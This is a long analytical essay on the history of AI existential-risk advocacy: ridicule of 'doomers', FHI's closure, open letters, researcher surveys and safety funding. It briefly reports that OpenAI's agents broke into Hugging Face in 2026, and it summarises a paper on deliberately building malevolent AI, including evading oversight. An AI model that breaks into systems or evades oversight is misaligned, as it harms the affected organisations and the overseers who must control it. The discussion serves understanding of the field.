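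Others blamed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university rebuked staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned and told Bostrom that he delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg accepts part of this criticism, writing that FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

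The faculty and FHI also disagreed about what counts as good research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Sandberg confirms that the institute gave little weight to credentials and mainstream acceptance. Ridicule alone can hardly explain FHI's lack of academic prestige, since the institute chose not to compete for it. One academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" the institute, which may have reflected contempt for the subject, irritation with the management or both.

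Bostrom's own conduct also damaged the institute's reputation. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, which a critic had found, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom said the university told him the email had not influenced the institute's closure.

Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, outlived FHI in the same faculty. He describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". This suggests that the faculty could tolerate the subject when researchers presented it in a familiar form. FHI's eccentric style and poor management seem to have done it more harm than any comparison of AI risk to religion, which nobody gave as a reason for the closure.

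### Turning points

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, gave the argument an academic publisher and a large audience. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. The letter made safety research respectable, and because it did not mention extinction, people who thought Bostrom was wrong could sign it too.

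The statement that leaders of AI companies signed in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, was much more direct. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes its opening words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Nobody who thought the danger was a fantasy could honestly have signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed.

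Governments then took up the subject officially, and thirty countries nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition, published in January 2025, discussed loss of control alongside harms that AI already causes, and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

The largest public statement from inside the industry, the letter "Pacing the Frontier", came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 people who signed it on the first day worked at companies building frontier AI models. They included Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put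 the number of signatories above 1,200 a day later.

The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). By Nolan's account, CNN's headline overstates the request, which was for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms, saying that the world may "at some point in the future" need to pace AI development (statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*).

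The letter shows that an employee could publicly express concern alongside their chief executive. Ten years earlier, Etzioni had published a colleague's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. But the signatories were a small fraction of the staff at companies as large as Google and Meta, and their signatures are not evidence that the danger is real.

Most of these steps followed an advance in AI or an incident, so they are hard to credit to endorsements alone. Selman had attributed his colleagues' earlier change of mind mainly to technical progress. Sam Altman, a leading proponent of acceleration according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Critics kept using the religious labels in 2016, 2023 and 2026. The labels may have delayed acceptance, but they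 did not prevent it once AI systems became more capable.

### What researchers tell surveys

Surveys can reveal concern that people keep quiet about at work, because respondents don't have to defend their answers to colleagues. In an early survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. They drew part of their sample from AGI conferences, where one would expect to find people who believe AGI is coming.

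AI Impacts, a research group that FHI staff helped to start, has surveyed a broader sample since 2016, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which researchers gave this a 50 percent chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the fourth survey, from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. But the answers depend heavily on the question. Researchers in the fourth survey gave 2098 as the date when machines could automate every occupation.

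The fourth survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent did so across three versions of the question, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

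| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question | Extinction or similar: median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers in the final sample | Extinction or similar: median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | 30.4% find it very plausible that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years; 7.8% find it not at all plausible |
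| *Svenska Dagbladet*, 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Opinion divided, with some estimates of 60–80% |

AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and only about 10 percent replied, which leaves a lot of room for error. About 760 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If everyone who did not reply would have given a lower one, the true share among the 19,874 addresses invited would be about 4 percent. That assumption is extreme, but people who worry about AI may well be more willing to answer questions about it. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

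Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a similar question, and their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to the audience having chosen to attend.

Surveys are weak evidence about the size of the danger, because the numbers are personal estimates of something that has never happened, but they are better evidence about the standing of the concern among researchers. Even in 2016, the year of Etzioni's headline that experts saw no threat, the median researcher in the first AI Impacts survey gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Many researchers therefore took the possibility more seriously than its public reputation would suggest. This fits the ridicule explanation, though someone can also give a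 5 percent chance to a disaster and think nothing useful can be done about it yet. The share of respondents who told AI Impacts that society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Many AI experts accept that catastrophic risks deserve concern but are not very familiar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a 2025 survey of 111 experts, of whom 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for the advocates' point that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any aim. Ridicule may have kept this idea out of the classroom, but specialists are often unfamiliar with neighbouring fields.

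### The labels in 2026

Anthropic's critics still use the labels, and "doomer" has become an ordinary word in news reports. In September 2026, Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* relayed in Greek a Bloomberg article that said the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation brought them back.

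Some insiders also still regard the fear as an ideology. In her essay that September, *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) drew on years of building and researching AI to argue that beliefs common in the technology industry help to explain its contradictions. Her experience makes it hard to dismiss her as an outsider. But her account of where the fear comes from, like others, does not settle whether it is justified.

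Many dissenting researchers don't use labels. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the *Svenska Dagbladet* poll, in which some respondents called the risk low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak, while others thought nobody knew enough to make an estimate. The highest risk estimates came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most respondents to the Cybernews poll thought the greatest dangers came from how people use AI and how it affects society, and that 48.5 percent expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good. Nearly 40 percent nevertheless wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. These researchers disagree with the advocates about the evidence, so a more polite movement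 would not necessarily persuade them.

### Changes in tone

The labels seem to have had a clearer effect on how advocates talk than on where they can work. Yampolskiy repeats advice from a 2016 study on introducing people to AI risk, which recommends mentioning credible figures such as Stephen Hawking, avoiding overly vivid disasters, and leaving out science fiction unless the attention it held would outweigh the damage to the field's credibility. The 2015 open letter and *Concrete Problems* took much the same approach. Yampolskiy himself was less cautious, and urged safety researchers to be uncompromising to widen the range of views people consider acceptable.

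Researchers can change their tone without changing their research. A study of how a robot can avoid breaking vases will have the same results whether or not a fear of superintelligence motivated it. But the change of tone may leave the public unaware of how worried the researchers are. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. His is one account, and executives have other reasons to sound calm, including customers and investors.

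Employees of AI companies have had legal reasons to keep quiet. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked for protection from retaliation, a more serious threat than mockery.

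By 2026 some of the most cautious speakers had become blunt. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, a paper that kept superintelligence out of its discussion, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That month Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He described machines that could design deadly viruses, the kind of vivid scenario that advocates had learned to avoid.

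Hinton's Nobel Prize makes him harder to mock than Yudkowsky, but he also makes a more modest claim. He tentatively puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 percent, while Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Listeners who take Hinton more seriously may be deferring to the prize, or may find his claim easier to believe.

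## What the labels did to funding

In February 2011 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 in the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's salary was $80,000, and some visiting fellows worked only for room and board. In 2025 philanthropists gave AI safety about a thousand times the institute's old annual budget.

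People disagree about how ridicule and alarm affected this funding. Yampolskiy argues that misplaced scepticism keeps resources away from safety work. Some AI researchers feared that alarm would scare funders away from AI as a whole. Geraci argued that apocalyptic promises influenced public spending on technology.

### The figures

Most of the figures below come from donors, recipients or people who sympathise with them.

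| Year | Money for AI safety | Amount | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Singularity Institute's yearly income | $0.5–0.7 million | Self-reported |
| 2015 | Elon Musk's gift through the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Reported by the recipient |
| 2017 | All AI safety work | About $9 million | Estimate by effective altruists |
| 2019 | Effective altruist donors | About $40 million | Estimate from grant records |
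| 2021 | Cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute | $665 million | Value of the gift, which the institute could also spend on other risks |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund, February to August | About $32 million | Estimate from grant records; some recipients may never have got the money |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | About $46 million | Grant records |
| 2023 | Safety teams at four AI companies | $19–54 million a year | Outside guess from staff numbers and salaries |
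| 2023 | British government taskforce, now the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Government announcement |
| 2023–24 | US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme | $20 million | Agency announcement |
| 2025 | Eight philanthropic funders | About $550 million | Partly self-reported, partly guesses |
| 2026 | Philanthropic funders, expected | About $1.8 billion | Forecast |

The last two totals are sums of entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants or jobs in the field. It calls many of its numbers best guesses and warns that some money may appear twice, because funders also give to one another. About $400 million of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. The 2026 forecast is much less reliable. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, the bulletin doubled the growth in a running total over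 the first half of the year.

The estimate for companies is also rough, because it multiplies a guessed number of safety staff by about twice their salary. For Anthropic, which had 164 employees at the time, that meant 10 to 40 people at $600,000 each. The method probably leaves out much of the cost of computing. The British money funded a taskforce whose job went beyond research on loss of control.

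MIRI missed most of the growth. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which summarises the institute's tax filings, puts its 2024 expenses at $6.51 million and its revenue at $1.53 million. It could run at a loss because it had savings, and two cryptocurrency donors had given it almost $20 million in 2021.

Companies building AI had far more money than safety work throughout. In December 2015, the year of Musk's gift, he and other backers pledged more than $1 billion to OpenAI. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in the company, over 200 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. If they spent the full amount, the yearly average would be more than 200 times the philanthropic total for AI safety in 2025. These announcements are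 promises by companies with a stake in the outcome, but even a tenth of that spending would be more than 20 times the safety total.

### A refusal on the record

Yampolskiy gives no example of anyone losing a grant because of ridicule. The best-documented refusal came from GiveWell, which had no obvious contempt for the subject. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer said he was interested in the people around the institute partly because many of them thought analytically about how to do the most good.

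In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. He wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued, and that the work might even make a catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that the institute had the right structure and staff. He rejected the argument that even a small chance that the institute was right justified a donation.

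Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and largely accepted the criticism. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or wrong in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. *SIAI*, an examination of the institute's tax filings from 2002 to 2009, reports that gathering the data led its writer to believe a donation was worthwhile.

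None of Karnofsky's published objections was that the subject was embarrassing. But he later wrote that he had been generally sceptical of the community that introduced him to MIRI, so he may have judged the argument partly by the people who believed it, as Cegłowski would recommend four years later. Karnofsky eventually changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, became the largest funder of AI safety and made grants to MIRI.

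One refusal can't show how often ridicule affected funding decisions. Funders rarely publish their reasons for turning people down, and a programme officer who feared looking foolish probably wouldn't say so in writing. Researchers who expected a refusal may not have applied.

Advocates also blamed the shortage of money on the field's own vocabulary. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote in *Unethical Research* that researchers were working on overlapping problems under names such as "Friendly AI", "Singularity Research", "Superintelligence Control" and "Machine Ethics", and that this confusion hindered the sharing of information and limited recognition, publication and funding. A funder who wanted to support the work would have had trouble finding all of it.

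### When mockery can cut a budget

Public mockery has sometimes cost researchers money. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* compares the Luddite Award to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire often used them to mock government-funded research, claiming to expose waste. One target was the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and in 1981 he persuaded Congress to bar NASA from spending money on it.

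Proxmire could do this because he was a senator with a say over the budget he was mocking. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had no say over AI safety funding, and in 2016 the field had little public money to lose. The field's main donors were rich individuals, who did not have to defend their choices to a committee. Ridicule is more likely to influence an agency, whose staff must justify each grant to colleagues and politicians.

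The NSF's programme for AI safety started late, eight years after Musk's gift, which fits the idea that the subject's reputation held public money back. But an association with science fiction did not rule a project out, since the NSF had helped to pay for Weld and Etzioni's work on Asimov's First Law in 1994. Their project dealt with a particular type of program and had a method that other researchers could try. The 2023 programme likewise called for concrete work, such as better ways to monitor systems in high-stakes settings and to find unexpected behaviour by examining their internal logic. An engineer could support this work without expecting a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, one of the advocates' own donors, contributed $5 million of the programme's $20 million.

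### The dates of ridicule and money

Funding for AI safety grew along with the ridicule, even after the harshest attacks, which suggests that ridicule did not starve the field. When Horgan attacked belief in the Singularity in 2008 and Lanier mocked it in 2010, the Singularity Institute was operating on a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Musk gave his $10 million in 2015, and the think tank nominated "alarmists" for its Luddite Award that December. In 2016 Cegłowski gave his talk, and Etzioni published an article quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Over the next three years, estimated funding rose from about $9 million to about $40 million. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023, Andreessen called the advocates a cult in June, and Britain held its summit on AI that autumn.

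These dates show that ridicule didn't stop the funding, but funding might have grown faster without it. They don't show that ridicule helped, although the Luddite Award gave the advocates some publicity. Funding and ridicule probably had a common cause. As AI improved and famous people started to worry about it, the subject attracted both donors and people who wanted to make fun of it. The sequence in 2015 suggests that attention to the money sometimes provoked the ridicule.

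The timing gives even less reason to blame the labels for the scarce funding before 2010. The harshest recorded attacks came later, and Karnofsky's criticism shows that the institute had other problems. Comparing AI safety with climate, a better-regarded cause, doesn't settle whether the labels reduced funding either. Coefficient Giving calls AI safety underfunded, and notes that philanthropists spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on reducing climate risk in 2023. But climate campaigners also face ridicule, and they can point to measured warming, so the gap could reflect the difference in evidence as much as the difference in reputation.

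### The fear of another AI winter

AI researchers who disliked the warnings often worried about their own budgets. ITIF (2016), the think tank behind the Luddite Award, gave the same worry as a reason for the award. The "alarmists" won 27 percent of a public vote, ahead of nominees such as paper companies that opposed electronic labels. Gizmodo Australia quotes ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, as saying that the campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research, other than money for how to control" it. He evidently thought safety research would be the only part of the field to benefit from the alarm.

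Researchers had reason to fear a collapse in funding, because AI had already been through several, known as "AI winters". The British cuts that followed the 1973 report were part of the first, and the American defence research agency reduced its support in the mid-1970s. Another winter followed in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Some sceptics argue that public talk of risk could lead to regulation and another winter, an objection Yampolskiy lists as "Keep it Quiet". McCarthy had voiced a similar worry about research support in his dispute with Weizenbaum.

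The AI winters are a poor precedent for this fear, though. Funders withdrew because AI had delivered less than its champions promised, not because they thought it would work too well. The winters show the danger of exaggeration, and risk advocates can exaggerate too. Someone who warns that superhuman AI is near makes the same prediction as someone selling it, and may disappoint the same funders. Yampolskiy credits the sceptics of AI's early decades with toning down its forecasts, which he thinks improved the research that got funded.

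### The paper on malevolent AI

The clearest case of researchers objecting to a warning because of money involves *Unethical Research*. In it, Pistono, an independent researcher, and Yampolskiy observed that computer security experts publish attacks as well as defences, so that defenders know what to expect. Hundreds of papers proposed ways to make AI safe, but the two knew of none on how somebody might deliberately build a harmful system. They set out to provide general guidelines on this, leaving out details that would help a criminal exploit weaknesses nobody could quickly fix.

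Pistono and Yampolskiy's basic method was to reverse safety advice. Someone who wanted a dangerous AI could connect it to the internet without testing it, give it unlimited personal data, set goals without checking their side effects, and put it in charge of power plants or financial markets. The designer would also want to work in secret and avoid oversight, and could try to prevent an oversight board from forming by making the dangers look more disputed than they were. Pistono and Yampolskiy took their examples of this from evolution and climate change, where people had politicised the science or attached a religious ideology to one side. They did not accuse any critic of AI risk of doing this.

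Pistono and Yampolskiy also listed who might want to build a malevolent AI, including armies, governments, criminals and doomsday cults. The list includes "AI risk deniers," who might ignore precautions while trying to prove that AI is harmless, and AI safety researchers, who, if unethical, might build a dangerous system to justify their funding and keep their jobs. The two advocates raised the charge of careerism against their own field before Andreessen did, and in a more extreme form.

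By Yampolskiy's account, this paper led senior researchers to contact its authors about AI funding. He did not say who or how many they were, or whether they asked for any changes. His account is good evidence that some established researchers worried about the effect of alarm on budgets, but it doesn't show whether their worry was justified. Concern for reputation might have led a junior author who received the same private messages to choose another topic.

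Yampolskiy's funding partly insulated him from such pressure. Other researchers thought his paper too alarming, but its acknowledgements thank Musk and the Future of Life Institute, who shared his concern about AI, for a grant to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that supported some of his work.

### Whether alarm reduced AI funding

The feared cuts to AI funding did not happen. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied to ITIF that AI had received more investment than ever during the two years when the debate over risk heated up. They cited Musk's $10 million, $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation, and the billion-dollar pledge to OpenAI, which they called arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history.

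Tegmark was not a neutral witness, because he presided over the institute that had received Musk's money, but later investment has supported his view. The growth in investment shows that alarm did not outweigh whatever was attracting investors, mainly the success of neural networks. Alarm may still have deterred a little investment, but such a small effect would be impossible to see in figures rising this fast.

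Russell and Tegmark argued that accidents were a greater threat to AI budgets than warnings about AI were. Their example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. If safety research prevents such failures, it helps protect AI funding, which critics feared it would reduce.

OpenAI's founding suggests that alarm may even have raised spending on AI. Musk helped fund the company while warning that AI research risked "summoning the demon", and ITIF admitted that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI as he did. Pistono and Yampolskiy called the new company a promising step, especially if it also worked on preventing malevolent AI. Fear of what others might build was one reason to start the company, which added a well-funded competitor to the race that the advocates feared.

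### Money that followed apocalyptic hopes

Geraci's argument is about people who looked forward to transcendent machines. According to the publisher's summary of his *Apocalyptic AI*, the hope of uploading minds influenced agencies such as the NSF and helped make robotics and AI research a priority. His 2010 article gives examples of how believers reached funders.

In 2001 the NSF and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on improving human performance. Mihail Roco, the NSF's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, an NSF programme director, edited the proceedings and argued that human enhancement should be a national priority. Bainbridge later helped to found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible.

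Congress then invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a bill on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The bill became law in December 2003. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. In 2007 a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the Singularity and cited Kurzweil.

Google and several entrepreneurs also helped fund Kurzweil's Singularity University, which opened on a NASA site in California. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Geraci thought the university's location and backers showed how far these beliefs had reached into government and business.

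This is good evidence of access and prestige, but weaker evidence of an effect on funding. Nanotechnology also had support from companies and scientists who did not expect to live forever, and Geraci does not separate their influence from Kurzweil's. The spending he says doubled was for nanotechnology, not robotics, and he says himself that robotics does not depend on such promises.

The hopeful movement helped finance the fearful one on a small scale. The Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil's admirers gathered, and told GiveWell that the event made a slight profit. After 2015 fear became the more important motive, since Musk and other large donors gave because they thought AI might be catastrophic. That motive does not discredit the spending, though critics could call it apocalyptic, because anyone who paid for a defence against asteroids would also be acting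 on a belief that one might hit the earth.

### A few private donors

Private donors kept the work going when it had little academic standing. They could fund a subject that had no journal or department, and could do so based on a conversation. This left the work dependent on a handful of people. Thiel supplied between a third and a half of the Singularity Institute's income in 2010–11, and Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 total in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

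Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2022 Coefficient Giving also provided about 40 percent of the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals. Another large donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86 percent of that fund's 2025 grants went to AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

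Critics who call AI safety an insiders' movement are partly right about its finances. The same donor may have paid for a safety paper, a training programme and a survey. This does not make the paper wrong, but it means one donor's view of which risks matter can decide what researchers study. Researchers who disagree with that view have few other places to apply for funding. Coefficient Giving has itself said it is glad to have more independent advisers and funds in the field.

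The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX in 2022 made the dependence look much worse. Its Future Fund opened that February and by August had granted about $32 million for AI safety, roughly 70 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave the field in all of 2023. The grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit lab building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell. AI Impacts got $250,000 for its survey of AI researchers, so critics who doubted the survey's neutrality could point to a donor later convicted of fraud.

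FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Recipients of many of the latest grants had to return the money. According to one recollection, some people had left their jobs to start safety organisations and then had to compete for less funding. Later that month Gebru argued in *Wired* that effective altruism, with support from people like Bankman-Fried, was promoting a dangerous version of AI safety. The researchers had not committed the fraud, and most had no way of knowing about it. But a field with many independent funders would have lost less money, and its critics could not have associated so much of it with one man.

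Safety groups may find it harder to stay independent of the next large donor. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that it will give about $250 million in 2026. Its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, whose models many of its grantees will be testing.
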